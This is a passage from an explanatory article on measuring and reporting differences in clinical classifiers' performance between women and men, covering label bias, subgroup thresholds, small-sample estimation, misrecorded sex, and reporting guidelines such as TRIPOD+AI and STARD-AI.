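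Biased labels can do more damage when the model can tell the groups apart, because it can then learn a separate rule for each group and reproduce the doctors' mistakes in one of them. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports that classifiers recognised group membership from medical images with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.99, and that sex was especially hard to recognise from photographs of the retina.

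Biased labels can also distort the threshold. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), researchers deliberately mislabelled mammograms from one group of scanners. Sensitivity for that group was 90% when they chose the threshold using correct labels and 52% when they used the biased labels.

However, poor labels are not always less accurate for women than for men. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) found that the automatic label "no finding" was correct only 64% of the time in one large X-ray collection, with no significant difference between the sexes.

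### What the best possible model would do

Pfohl and colleagues ask how the best possible model should perform when the data are plentiful and the diagnoses correct. They distinguish two causal directions. What is measured, such as blood pressure, can help cause a disease, or a disease can cause what is measured, as pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray. In each direction, the groups can differ in two ways, or in both at once. The last two columns show what the groups must have in common for the best model to perform equally well on them.

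| Setting | What differs between women and men | Best model without sex | Best model with sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of measurements, but not the risk they imply | Same mix of measurements or of predicted risk | Same mix of measurements or of predicted risk |
| Outcome shift | The risk that the same measurements imply | None of these is enough | Same mix of predicted risk |
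| Label shift | Prevalence, but not how ill or healthy people look | Same prevalence | Same mix of predicted risk |
| Presentation shift | How ill or healthy people look, but not prevalence | None of these is enough | Same mix of predicted risk |

In each of these settings, even the best possible model generally performs differently for women and men on at least one measure. The two-risk-group example is a covariate shift, where a given test result indicates the same risk for both sexes but fewer women than men have the high-risk result.

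Equal performance does not show fairness either. Under label shift, a model that ignores sex has the same miss and false alarm rates in women and men. But if the disease is rarer in women, the same score means a lower risk for a woman than for a man, and the model overestimates her risk. Pfohl and colleagues add that fairness also depends on how decisions based on the model affect people's health.

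They suggest adding a weighted evaluation to the stratified figures. To check the results for women, the evaluator weights all patients, women and men together, so that the distribution of some variable matches the women's. In the two-risk-group example, 35% of all patients had the high-risk result, compared with 20% of women. After weighting to 20%, sensitivity among all patients is 60%, the same as among women, so the mix of test results explains the whole gap in sensitivity.

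Now suppose that a low-risk result meant an actual risk of 20% for women and 10% for men. Sensitivity would be 43% in women and 48% in the weighted group. The remaining 5-point gap shows that the same test result corresponds to different risks in women and men.

This comparison is a form of conditional independence test, which checks whether sex still helps to predict the disease once the measurements are known. If sex does help, a model without it will be miscalibrated for at least one sex, and adding it should improve the model. Weighting by predicted risk instead of by measurements tests whether women and men with the same score are equally likely to have the disease.

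A bad model can pass these tests. A classifier that ignores sex may have learned little about measurements typical of women. It then does equally badly for the few men who share those measurements, so weighting by measurements removes the gap between the sexes. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using the weighted results alongside the unweighted ones. Both can mislead if the data are unrepresentative, for example because women reached the hospital only when they were very ill. The evaluator then has to make explicit assumptions about how patients came to be included in the data.

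### Unequal misses matter whatever the cause

Being sent home untreated harms an ill woman just as much when the model is well calibrated. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge this objection and accept that the consequences for patients could be equally harmful whatever the cause. They reply that biased data make it hard even to tell whether a model is biased. That is a good reason to fix the data, but it does not answer the objection when the diagnoses in the data are correct.

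Even the best possible model is only the best for the measurements it has. Suppose a second test could divide the 800 low-risk women into 160 with a 40% risk and 640 with a 2.5% risk. Flagging those 160 would find 64 more ill women and add 96 false alarms, and women's sensitivity would rise from 60% to 92%. The original gap was a good reason to look for a better test, even though the model was not at fault.

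Evaluators need to know the cause of a gap in miss rates to choose a remedy. Recruiting more women will not correct biased diagnoses, and a new threshold will not help a model that cannot distinguish ill women from healthy ones. A gap means that one sex bears more of the harm from missed disease, which is reason enough to report and investigate it, but it does not prove that the model is unfair.

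### A separate threshold for each sex

Flagging women at a lower score finds more ill women without retraining the model. In the earlier example with equal AUROCs, lowering the women's threshold from 1 to 0.5 would raise their sensitivity from 69% to 84%, the same as the men's. If 10% of women were ill, the clinic would find 15 more cases and raise 83 more false alarms per thousand women. The AUROC would stay the same because the ranking would not change.

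The case for separate thresholds is strongest when the scores are miscalibrated. In that example, a score of 0.5 in a woman and 1 in a man both meant a 10% risk, so separate thresholds would treat equal risks equally. Correcting the women's probabilities would do the same. Even when the risk estimates are accurate, different thresholds can make sense if the treatment is more dangerous for one sex.

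Without such a reason, separate thresholds mean that a woman gets a further test while a man at the same risk does not. They also require a reliable record of each patient's sex and enough cases to set each threshold. Hwang and colleagues used separate thresholds to cut a combined measure of the gaps in error rates from 0.384 to 0.164. But there were only 13 reinjured women, so detecting one more or one fewer of them changes women's sensitivity by 8 percentage points.

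Finding more cases does not guarantee better health. A trial in ten hospitals, *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*, introduced the thresholds of 16 and 34 ng/L, which identified five times as many additional women as men with heart muscle injury. But women received about half as many treatments for coronary disease as men, and their rate of later heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths did not clearly change (hazard ratio 1.11, interval 0.92 to 1.33). A Swedish registry study of 12,489 patients, *Sex-specific effects of implementing a high-sensitivity troponin I assay*, also found no clear improvement in outcomes.

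The right choice of threshold can differ between two uses of the same blood test. Doctors also use troponin to rule out a heart attack, at a much lower level. American College of Cardiology's *Uniform or Sex-Specific Troponin Thresholds to Rule Out MI* (2024) describes a study of 16,792 patients that used a rule-out threshold of 5 ng/L for everyone. That threshold was safe and effective in both sexes, according to MIMS's *Uniform threshold to rule out MI works well in male, female patients* (2024).

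## What can be done when groups are very small or sex is poorly recorded?

A single result for all women can hide differences among them, just as a pooled result can hide differences between women and men. Suppose a classifier is tested on 400 ill people, 100 for each combination of sex and age group, and correctly identifies the following numbers of them.

| | Under 65 | 65 or over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
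| Women | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 160 of 200 |
| Men | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 160 of 200 |

Sensitivity is 80% in both sexes, but the classifier misses three times as many older women as older men, and three times as many younger men as younger women.

Splitting by age as well as sex would reveal this, but each further split leaves fewer people in each group. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, used a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of the 2,689 women, 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of gender, age and race had fewer than 25 patients. Their model predicted readmission to hospital within 30 days, so its miss rate is calculated only from patients who were readmitted. If one in ten were readmitted, that would be about 62 of the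 women over 80, and perhaps one or none of the six Hispanic women in that group.

### Searching for hidden groups

Evaluators don't always know which combinations to check. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for groups that nobody had defined in advance. The researchers trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. A separate, general-purpose image model turned each X-ray into a list of numbers, and a clustering program grouped images with similar numbers and similar scores from the heart model. The program used neither the patients' sex nor their diagnoses. The researchers fitted 15 clusters on one set of images and applied them to another 22,281.

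| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 48% | 94% |
| Women | 46% | 93% |
| Body mass index above 40 | 47% | 91% |
| Cluster with many men and high body mass index | 10% | 95% |
| Cluster with many women, support devices and high scores | 59% | 83% |

Neither sex nor a very high body mass index made much difference alone, yet the model found only a tenth of the cases in a cluster associated with both. Men with a very high index were more common in this cluster than elsewhere, but it also included other people, so the sensitivity for those men has to be calculated directly.

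The clustering method also exaggerates these gaps. It groups images partly by the model's scores, so some clusters consist largely of images with low scores, and a cluster in which every score is below the threshold necessarily has a sensitivity of zero. AUROC is a better check, though a narrow range of scores can lower it too. Only one of the 15 clusters had an AUROC significantly different from the rest, and it was not the one with the heavy men. The sensitivity interval for the cluster with the heavy men, 10 points either side, implies that it had only about 35 to 40 images with an enlarged heart.

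Bissoto and colleagues checked their method in three ways. First, they added two artificial marks to X-rays, each more common in images with an enlarged heart, and the method separated all four combinations of marks with little mixing. Second, they compared the recorded characteristics of each real cluster with everyone else's, correcting for the number of tests, and could explain some clusters but not others. Third, they noticed many pacemakers in one cluster where the model performed poorly, and retrained the model to do better on that cluster. Balanced accuracy on pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, but only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the gain may be due to chance.

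*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) describes another kind of search, which splits people by recorded characteristics. The method sorts people by one characteristic at a time, adds up the prediction errors in that order and splits the group where the running total departs most from what chance would produce. It then repeats the search in each part. In one simulation, an essay-marking program penalised only boys who wrote on one of two topics. With 800 essays, the better of two versions of the method found the problem in all 200 simulated data sets. But in a simpler simulation with 500 people, the chance of detecting a bias against a minority fell from 91% when the minority had 100 members to 32% when it had 50.

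### Borrowing strength from related groups

Six Hispanic women over 80 say little about how well a model works for such women, but other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80 provide some evidence. The structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues combines this evidence in three steps:

1. Calculate the chosen figure, such as the miss rate, separately for each group.
2. Describe each group's figure as a common level plus adjustments for its gender, age and race, and one for its exact combination. Average clinical characteristics, such as the number of earlier hospital stays, can add further adjustments.
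3. Choose the common level and adjustments that minimise

sum over groups of (fitted figure − raw figure)² ÷ variance + λ × sum of the absolute adjustments

Larger groups have smaller variance, so their raw figures count for more. The penalty λ limits adjustments that the data barely support. If λ is zero, the method returns the raw figures, and if it is very large, every group gets the same figure. λ is set between these extremes by cross-validation.

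To test structured regression, the researchers drew 20 samples of 5,000 from 73,988 hospital admissions and treated results from the full set as the true values. The fitted figures were much closer to those values than the raw ones, especially in groups of 25 or fewer, though the errors are plotted without an overall percentage. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two older, simpler methods were about as accurate as structured regression. The method assumes that sampling variance depends on group size in the same way for every group, and it helps most when a few adjustments explain most of the differences between groups.

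Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, start from a similar description of each group:

true figure = shared level + sex effect + age effect + effect of the combination

SureMap treats each kind of effect as a random draw from a normal distribution with its own spread. It first calculates the raw figures and a common estimate of their sampling variance. It then chooses the spreads that minimise Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates the error of the final figures without using the true ones. It uses these spreads to combine each group's data with those of related groups. If performance differs a lot by age but hardly at all by sex, the figure for older women will draw more on older men than on younger women.

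SureMap can also use results from other organisations that run the same model. Khodak and colleagues tested it on an income classifier in 50 US states and territories, using a tenth of the available census data. SureMap halved the error in a typical state compared with separate raw figures, although the error was larger in two states. In speech recognition, it cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Adding results from just one other organisation improved the estimates.

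SureMap assumes that the errors in the raw figures are normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when misses are rare and groups are tiny. With ten ill people, the observed miss rate can only be a multiple of 10%, and if the true rate is 5%, the observed rate will usually be zero.

### How shrinkage can hide a real gap

Both methods pull small groups towards the others, which statisticians call shrinkage. A simpler version shows the risk:

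adjusted figure = overall figure + weight × (group's figure − overall figure)

weight = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ² ÷ n)

Here τ is how much the true figures typically vary between groups, σ² is the variance of one person's result, and n is the number of ill people in the group. Suppose overall sensitivity is 85%, τ is 5 percentage points, and a classifier finds 60% of ill women over 80.

| Ill women over 80 | Found | Weight | Adjusted sensitivity |
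|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 0.28 | 78% |
| 200 | 120 | 0.80 | 65% |

With 20 cases, shrinkage reduces a gap of 25 points to 7. The adjusted figure of 78% is the better estimate if the low figure was bad luck, but if the classifier really does find only 60% of these women, shrinkage has hidden most of the problem. The adjusted figure's 95% interval doesn't help much either, because it runs from about 70% to 86% and so includes the overall 85%. The interval for the raw figure, 39% to 78%, excludes it.

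Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates are biased towards less disparity and could make a model look fairer than it is. They recommend looking at confidence intervals, but the example shows that an interval based on the same assumption about τ can be misleading in the same way. Publishing the raw counts next to the adjusted figures lets readers see how much of a group's result comes from its own members.

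### Groups too small for any test

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* proposes a different test for small groups instead of a better estimate. It mainly compares how often a classifier gives a positive result inside and outside a group. If each side has at least 30 positive and 30 negative results, it uses an ordinary test based on the normal distribution. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test, which starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely and then updates this with the data. This test reports a disparity if the central 95% of plausible differences excludes zero.

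Some groups fall into a "no-power" zone, where even the most extreme result would not be significant. For example, if 90% of all people get a negative result, a group whose members all get negative results needs at least 35 members before its rate is significantly higher. If all n members get negative results, the lower limit for the group's rate is 0.025 to the power 1 ÷ (n + 1), which is just below 90% for 34 members and just above it for 35. Evaluators can calculate this minimum size before they collect any data.

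A group outside the zone can still be too small. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of ill people in the rest of a large test set. If a group has only one ill member and the classifier misses that person, the same formula gives a lower limit of 16% for the group's miss rate, so the test would show a disparity. Yet a single ill person has a 10% chance of being missed even if the classifier treats everyone alike. In such a tiny group, the starting assumption that all rates are equally likely has too much influence on the result.

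### The largest gap is usually too large

Someone who compares many groups may report only the largest gap between any two. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this figure and other common summaries of disparity are too high on average, because they include chance variation as well as real differences. In simulations that divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal-sized groups, the overstatement grew with the number of groups.

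In one of their examples, a classifier has a true accuracy of 80% in each of 100 groups of 50 people. The standard deviation of each group's observed accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50), or 5.7 percentage points. The best and worst groups would typically differ by about 28 points by chance alone.

Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the variance between groups instead, because its bias is easy to calculate. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance, so they subtract an estimate of the sampling variance. Bootstrap intervals need a second correction because resampling adds more chance variation. In simulations of four scenarios, 95% intervals with this correction contained the true variance 93% to 99.7% of the time, whereas intervals without it never did when all groups had equal accuracy. When they applied the method to an income classifier,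 apparent differences in sensitivity by age and race were no longer statistically significant.

A comparison of women with men doesn't have this bias if the evaluator keeps the sign of the gap, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average. The bias returns if the evaluator reports only the size of the gap, or picks the largest sex gap from many age groups or hospitals.

### When sex is missing

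Dropping patients with no recorded sex can bias a comparison if the classifier works unusually well or badly for them. A simple check is to calculate the largest and smallest gaps that the missing records could produce. In the earlier 1,000-patient example, the classifier found 42 of 60 ill women and 216 of 240 ill men, a gap of 20 points. Suppose there were ten more ill patients without a recorded sex, of whom it found five. If the five it missed were women and the five it found were men, the gap would be 26 points. If the five it missed were men and the five it found were women, the gap would still be 16 points, so the missing data could not account for the whole gap in this case.

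### When the record is wrong

A wrong entry puts a woman's result among the men's or a man's among the women's. If such errors are unrelated to whether the classifier finds the patient's disease, they make the two groups more alike:

observed gap = true gap × (share of recorded women who are women + share of recorded men who are men − 1)

If equal numbers of women and men are ill and 10% of each are recorded as the other sex, 90% of the ill people in each recorded group are recorded correctly, and a true 20-point gap appears as 16 points. If 800 men and 200 women are ill, the same error rate means that the group recorded as women contains 180 women and 80 men. That group is then 69% women, the group recorded as men is 97% men, and the 20-point gap appears as 13 points. If these two percentages add up to less than 100%, the gap appears in the opposite direction.

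The formula fails when patients whose sex is recorded wrongly are also more likely to be misclassified. For example, a poor image could make it harder both to guess a patient's sex and to detect disease. The table assumes 1,000 ill people of each sex.

| Errors in the record | True sensitivity, women and men | Observed sensitivity, women and men | Sex gap, true and observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of each sex, at random | 70% and 90% | 72% and 88% | +20 and +16 |
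| 100 women recorded as men, all found by the classifier | 70% and 90% | 67% and 91% | +20 and +24 |
| 100 women recorded as men, 60 of them missed | 80% and 80% | 84% and 76% | 0 and −8 |

In the last row, the classifier works equally well for women and men, but the record makes it look worse for men.

### Guessing gender from names and images

Some researchers infer gender when it was not recorded. The programming forum Stack Overflow does not collect its users' gender, and it dropped the question from its annual survey in 2023 because of privacy concerns. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026) therefore used genderComputer, a program that guesses gender from a person's name and country. It assigned a gender to 622,995 of about a million users who gave both.

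Amendola and colleagues compared the program with crowd workers who judged about 400 usernames. It recovered 90% of the names that the workers judged male but only 59% of those they judged female. The researchers then reviewed 18 disputed women's names and sided with the program on nine, which raised the figure for women to 83%. Because they rechecked only disputed names, the review was more likely to raise the program's score than to lower it. These figures don't measure agreement with how users describe themselves. Perceived gender suited the study because the researchers wanted to know how a user's gender appears to others. It would be a weaker basis for evaluating a clinical classifier.

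Missing 41% of the women makes the sample smaller, but it doesn't necessarily shrink the measured gap. Whether the gap shrinks depends on how many of the people labelled as women are women. Before the review, the workers agreed with 79% of the program's "female" labels and 93% of its "male" ones. If the people whose labels they disagreed with all belonged to the other gender, a 20-point gap would appear as about 14 points. Women who use male-sounding names to avoid prejudice may also differ from other women, and then the formula for random errors would not apply.

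Guesses of sex from photographs can be unreliable for some groups, as *Gender Shades* found for darker-skinned women. Evaluators can instead assign each person a probability, such as an 80% chance of being a woman. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) provides formulas for the resulting error and a way to recalculate the gap between women and men under different assumptions about how accurate the probabilities are. The error can be large if the average probability differs from the group's actual share of the population.

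### Transgender, intersex and non-binary people

A transgender man may appear as female in a column that records sex at birth and as male in one that records legal sex or gender identity. Which information matters depends on the classifier. For a program that looks for cervical cancer, the relevant fact is whether a patient has a cervix. Hormone treatment can change muscle mass, which may affect a program that relies on creatinine. If the concern is that doctors take women's symptoms less seriously, gender may matter more than anatomy.

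Intersex people have sex characteristics that do not all fit the usual definition of male or female, and a column with only two values cannot record this. Non-binary people have to choose one of two wrong answers or leave the field blank. Name-based software has the same limitation, as Amendola and colleagues acknowledge.

Recording sex at birth, gender identity and relevant anatomy in separate fields would make it possible to evaluate a classifier for transgender, intersex and non-binary people, but the numbers would often be small. If 100 people in a test set of 20,000 were transgender and 10% of them were ill, there would be ten cases. If the classifier found eight, the interval for sensitivity would be 49% to 94%. Combining all three groups into one "other" group would give more cases, but opposite errors could cancel out in the average. The results for women and men would barely change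 if the classifier failed for the 100 transgender people, so those results can't replace a separate check.

### Reporting on a group without a reliable rate

When a group is too small for a useful estimate, an evaluator can still report the counts, such as "found 4 of 6". This avoids suggesting that 67% is precise and lets others add the counts to their own.

Combining data from several years or hospitals makes groups larger, though sometimes not large enough. The diabetes records that Herlihy and colleagues used came from 130 hospitals over ten years. If Hispanic women over 80 were as common in all 73,988 admissions as in the sample of 5,000, they would account for about 90. With one in ten readmitted, the miss rate would depend on about nine cases.

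Combining data from several hospitals can also create a gap between women and men that exists at no single hospital. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of cases at one hospital and 70% at another, for women and men alike. If the first hospital has 180 ill men and 20 ill women, and the second has 20 ill men and 180 ill women, combined sensitivity is 88% for men and 72% for women. Calculating the gap within each hospital before averaging avoids this. The evaluator should also check that the model and threshold stayed the same over the years the data cover.

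Collecting more data is the best option when the group is large enough in the population, and deliberate oversampling makes it cheaper. Until then, clinicians can review the missed cases for a shared cause, such as an unusual image or an implanted device. These reviews can help decide what to test next, but they can't establish how common a problem is. Bissoto and colleagues also suggest sending patients to a specialist instead of relying on the program when it performs poorly for their group.

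Small counts can reveal private information. If a hospital reports one ill non-binary patient, colleagues or neighbours may be able to work out who it is. If the hospital leaves that cell blank but the same table lists 301 ill patients, of whom 60 are women and 240 are men, readers can find the missing number by subtraction. The hospital would have to hide another figure as well, or combine its results with those of other hospitals before publishing them.

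SureMap lets organisations exchange group averages and counts instead of patients' records, which Khodak and colleagues expect them to accept more readily. But the average for a group of one is that patient's own result, so even these summaries need protection. A trusted coordinator could collect them confidentially and release only totals that cover enough patients.

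## How should results for women and men be reported?

A good report lets readers recalculate every rate for women and for men and judge how far to trust it. For this, readers need the four counts for each sex and the choices behind those counts, such as what the column for sex contained and where the threshold came from. Barocas and colleagues argue that evaluators should document such choices because others cannot interpret the results without knowing them.

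### Choices to write down

Evaluators should state in the methods section who recorded each patient's sex and what the record contained. "Sex as entered by hospital staff at registration" is enough to warn readers that the category may not match a patient's identity or anatomy. If the evaluators inferred gender from names or photographs, they should describe the method and give its error rate.

The report should then give the numbers of women and men with and without the condition, in both the training and the test data. It should also give the number of people of each sex whom the evaluator left out, and the reasons. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a program that identifies faces. If evaluators test it only on photographs in which another program has already detected a face, they will not see any failures of detection. Leaving out unreadable medical scans can hide failures in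 the same way. Suppose that the evaluator in the 1,000-patient example had left out six ill women because the classifier could not read their scans. With them included, the classifier would have found 42 of 66 ill women, or 64%, instead of 42 of 60, or 70%.

Readers also need the threshold, the reason for it and whether the evaluator fixed it before seeing the test results.

Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a hypothesis stated in advance and account for other influences on performance, from exploratory ones, which look for problems that a later study could test. They consider most well-known evaluations exploratory. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends defining subgroups in advance instead of comparing them after seeing the results. An unplanned comparison is still worth publishing if the report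 labels it as unplanned.

Women and men in a test set may differ in other ways that affect the classifier's performance, such as age, hospital or scanner. A table of these characteristics by sex helps readers spot other explanations for a gap. In one face recognition test that Barocas and colleagues describe, the software failed more often to match photographs of Asian people, but the gap may have been due to differences in the time between the photographs being compared.

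Finally, the report should say who ran the evaluation and where. Outside evaluators may be more credible than a product's developers, but they often see only its outputs. A test on stored records doesn't show how clinicians respond when the classifier flags a patient, and their response can change how many ill women and men get treatment.

### A model report

The 1,000-patient example needs a few more invented details to make a complete report. Suppose that the developer trained the classifier on 3,000 other patients, and that the predicted risks in the test set add up to 240 expected cases among the men and 45 among the women. The methods section could then include this paragraph:

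> We took sex from the hospital record, where staff enter it at registration as female or male. Before the test, the clinic set the threshold at a predicted risk of 10%, because it accepts up to nine unnecessary referrals for each case found. We planned one main comparison, the gap in miss rates. All others are exploratory. We left out 30 patients with no recorded sex. Ten of them were ill, and the classifier found five.

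The last two sentences let a reader work out how much the missing records could affect the results. As the previous section showed, the gap in miss rates could be anywhere from 16 to 26 points, depending on the sex of ten such patients.

The results go in one table, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The sex gap is the figure for men minus the figure for women, in percentage points except in the last row.

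| | Men | Women | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: people (ill) | 2,400 (720) | 600 (180) | |
| Test data: people (ill) | 800 (240) | 200 (60) | |
| True positives | 216 | 42 | |
| False negatives | 24 | 18 | |
| False positives | 56 | 2 | |
| True negatives | 504 | 138 | |
| **Miss rate** | 10.0% (6.8 to 14.4) | 30.0% (19.9 to 42.5) | −20.0 (−32.9 to −9.0) |
| **False alarm rate** | 10.0% (7.8 to 12.8) | 1.4% (0.4 to 5.1) | +8.6 (4.3 to 11.5) |
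| **PPV** | 79.4% (74.2 to 83.8) | 95.5% (84.9 to 98.7) | −16.0 (−22.2 to −4.6) |
| **NPV** | 95.5% (93.3 to 96.9) | 88.5% (82.5 to 92.6) | +7.0 (2.4 to 13.1) |
| **Observed ÷ expected cases** | 1.00 (0.90 to 1.11) | 1.33 (1.08 to 1.65) | −0.33 (−0.66 to −0.06) |

The text beside the table should give the main result in words:

> The classifier missed 18 of 60 women with the disease (30%, 95% CI 20 to 43) and 24 of 240 men with the disease (10%, 7 to 14), a gap of 20 percentage points (9 to 33). It raised false alarms for 2 of 140 women without the disease (1.4%) and 56 of 560 men without it (10%). It underestimated women's risk. Because only 60 women had the disease, we cannot tell whether the gap in miss rates is moderate or very large.

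A calibration curve and an AUROC for each sex belong in the same section.

The table gives miss rates instead of sensitivities because people have trouble seeing differences between numbers close to 100%, as a NIST report cited by Barocas and colleagues warns. Sensitivities of 98% and 99% look almost the same, but the corresponding miss rates, 2% and 1%, make it obvious that one group's rate is twice the other's.

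The four counts take up little space, and readers can use them to check things that percentages alone don't show. For example, readers could have used the counts to tell whether the "false negative rates" in the study of anorexia on Twitter were really false alarm rates.

The sign of the gap matters too. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) lists sensitivity gaps of 6.2 and 7.2 points between women and men for two chest X-ray collections. Both are absolute values, so they don't show whether the models missed more disease in women or in men.

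### Common faults and how to correct them

| Fault | Example | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages without counts | "Sensitivity was 70% in women and 90% in men." | "The classifier found 42 of 60 women with the disease (70%, 95% CI 57 to 80) and 216 of 240 men (90%, 86 to 93)." |
| "No significant difference" from a small sample | "Sensitivity did not differ significantly by sex (p = 0.07)." | "The classifier found 15 of 20 women with the disease and 72 of 80 men, a gap of 15 points (−1 to 37). The sensitivities could be equal or very different." |
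| Only the ratio | "The classifier was three times as likely to miss the disease in women." | "The miss rate was 30% in women (18 of 60) and 10% in men (24 of 240), a gap of 20 points (9 to 33)." |
| Only the AUROC | "The model performed equally well in both sexes (AUROC 0.92)." | "The AUROC was 0.92 in both sexes. At the clinic's threshold, the model found 69 of 100 women with the disease and 84 of 100 men, a gap of 15 points (3 to 26)." |
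| Sex appears only among patient characteristics | "Of the 300 patients, 40 were women. Sensitivity was 88%." | "Six of the 40 women had the disease, and the classifier found four of them. That is too few to estimate sensitivity in women." |

The second fault is probably the most misleading. In the example, the observed gap is 15 points, but the true gap could be more than twice that.

The fifth is easy to overlook because listing the number of women in a paper makes it appear that they were considered. Even when the counts are too small to give a useful rate, a later review can combine them with results from other studies.

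The main text should report at least the miss rates for women and men and the difference between them. Publishing the separate results only in an appendix, as the ten-country study of the GRACE score did, is still better than leaving them out.

### Why a pass or a fail is not enough

Some evaluators set a limit, such as 5 percentage points, and report only whether the gap between women and men is within it. A classifier can then go from failing to passing because the gap fell from 5.1 to 4.9 points. Reporting the confidence interval would show readers how little has changed. If the interval extends 4 points either side of the gap, it moves only from 1.1–9.1 to 0.9–8.9.

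Even the computer's arithmetic can cause such a reversal. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and companies often run models at lower precision than the developers used. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) tested how this affects fairness evaluations. The study kept the trained models, test records, thresholds and evaluation code the same, and changed how the computer ran the models.

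Zhang and Chu used public data on income, employment, mortgage applications and hospital readmission among people with diabetes. They tested a logistic regression, a small neural network, decision trees and a language model with 4 billion parameters, and later added a second language model with 24 billion. In one set of tests, they changed only the precision of the multiplications and additions. In the other, they used low-precision set-ups common in practice, which can also round the model's stored weights and switch to different software.

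A change in a score can alter a decision only if the score crosses the threshold, so it affects only people whose scores were already close to it. Changing the arithmetic alone altered at most 41 of the smaller language model's 204,204 decisions and changed no verdicts under the tests planned in advance. The low-precision set-ups had a larger effect, and the lowest precision, which stores numbers in 8 bits, changed up to 4.1% of the readmission decisions.

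Zhang and Chu then looked at 60 pass-or-fail verdicts, each based on whether a gap between groups exceeded 5 points. The groups were defined by race, ethnicity, sex or age.

| Verdicts | Number | Changed in a low-precision set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval included the 5-point limit | 17 | 6 |
| Confidence interval excluded the limit | 43 | 0 |

All six verdicts that changed were ones the data had not settled. However, Zhang and Chu chose this way of dividing the verdicts after seeing the results. The 17 verdicts with gaps closest to 5 points also included all six changes, so distance from the limit alone would have identified them just as well. Three of the changes came from the readmission data. The other three were for mortgages and disappeared without the separate category for joint applications by people of different sexes or ethnicities.

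The larger language model gave a better test because Zhang and Chu decided in advance how to divide its verdicts into settled and unsettled. Two of the five unsettled verdicts changed, and none of the other 15 did. Both changes occurred in a comparison of women and men in which the model predicted whether each of 20,000 people was employed.

| | Full-precision reference | 8-bit set-up | 8-bit set-up, same number labelled employed |
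|---|---|---|---|
| People labelled employed | 44.7% | 54.4% | 44.7% |
| Gap in the share labelled employed | 5.67 points (fail) | 4.17 (pass) | 5.41 (fail) |
| Larger of the gaps in sensitivity and false alarm rate | 5.15 points (fail) | 3.94 (pass) | 4.81 (pass) |

The reference intervals were 4.3 to 7.0 points for the first gap and 3.3 to 7.0 for the second, so neither "fail" was certain. The 8-bit version passed partly because it labelled many more people as employed. When Zhang and Chu moved its threshold to label the same number as before, it failed again on the first gap and narrowly passed on the second. They conclude that the 8-bit version had not been shown to be fairer. A company that reported only the verdicts could have presented the 8-bit version as an improvement.

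A verdict can change between set-ups even when the confidence interval excludes the limit. When Zhang and Chu tried another threshold for the smaller language model, a gap with an interval of 6.5 to 8.1 points passed the 5-point test in the 8-bit set-up. The interval covers the uncertainty from testing a limited number of people, but not the effect of changing software. Zhang and Chu therefore recommend reporting the range of results across set-ups separately from the confidence interval.

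A clinic should test the classifier on the software and hardware it will use, and name them in the report. After an update, the evaluator can rerun the same test records and count how many decisions changed for women and for men. Each change matters when groups are small; in the 1,000-patient example, one changed decision for an ill woman would move women's miss rate by 1.7 percentage points.

If a hospital or buyer has to make a yes-or-no decision, the report can still use a limit on the gap. The gap is acceptable if its whole interval is within the limit, too large if the whole interval is beyond it, and unresolved otherwise. In the 1,000-patient example, the gap in miss rates is clearly larger than 5 points, but whether it is larger than 10 is unresolved.

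### What the reporting guidelines require

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out what researchers should report when they develop or evaluate a clinical prediction model. They call their checklist of 27 main items a minimum. In item 23a, the most relevant here, they ask researchers to report performance "with confidence intervals, including for any key subgroups (eg, sociodemographic)", and they suggest plots without requiring them.

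Item 23a is stronger than a suggestion to consider subgroups, but it lets researchers decide which ones are "key" and does not name sex. Researchers who reported results only by age could claim to have complied. Collins and colleagues ask researchers to say so if they think an item is irrelevant or don't have the information, so a study without results by sex should give a reason.

Several other items concern differences between groups. Researchers should describe known health inequalities (3c) and say whether they prepared the data similarly (7) and assessed the outcome consistently (8a) across groups. Item 8a is especially useful where doctors may have missed more disease in women than in men. Researchers should also report any differences across key demographic groups when describing the patients (20b) and discuss fairness when interpreting the results (25).

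STARD-AI, the guideline for diagnostic tests, is weaker on subgroups (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). Item 23 of its checklist covers "algorithmic bias and fairness assessments if undertaken", so researchers who never compared women with men have nothing to report under it. In the checklist filled in for one study that used sound recordings, item 23 and item 22 (sample size) are blank.

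STARD-AI is better in two other respects. Under item 30, researchers report a table of the test's results against the true diagnoses, which for a yes-or-no test means the four counts. Under item 15c, they report the threshold, why they chose it, and whether they chose it in advance. The equivalent TRIPOD+AI item, number 15, applies only to studies that develop a model, although the threshold matters just as much to someone evaluating an existing one.

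| Part of the report | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI |
|---|---|---|
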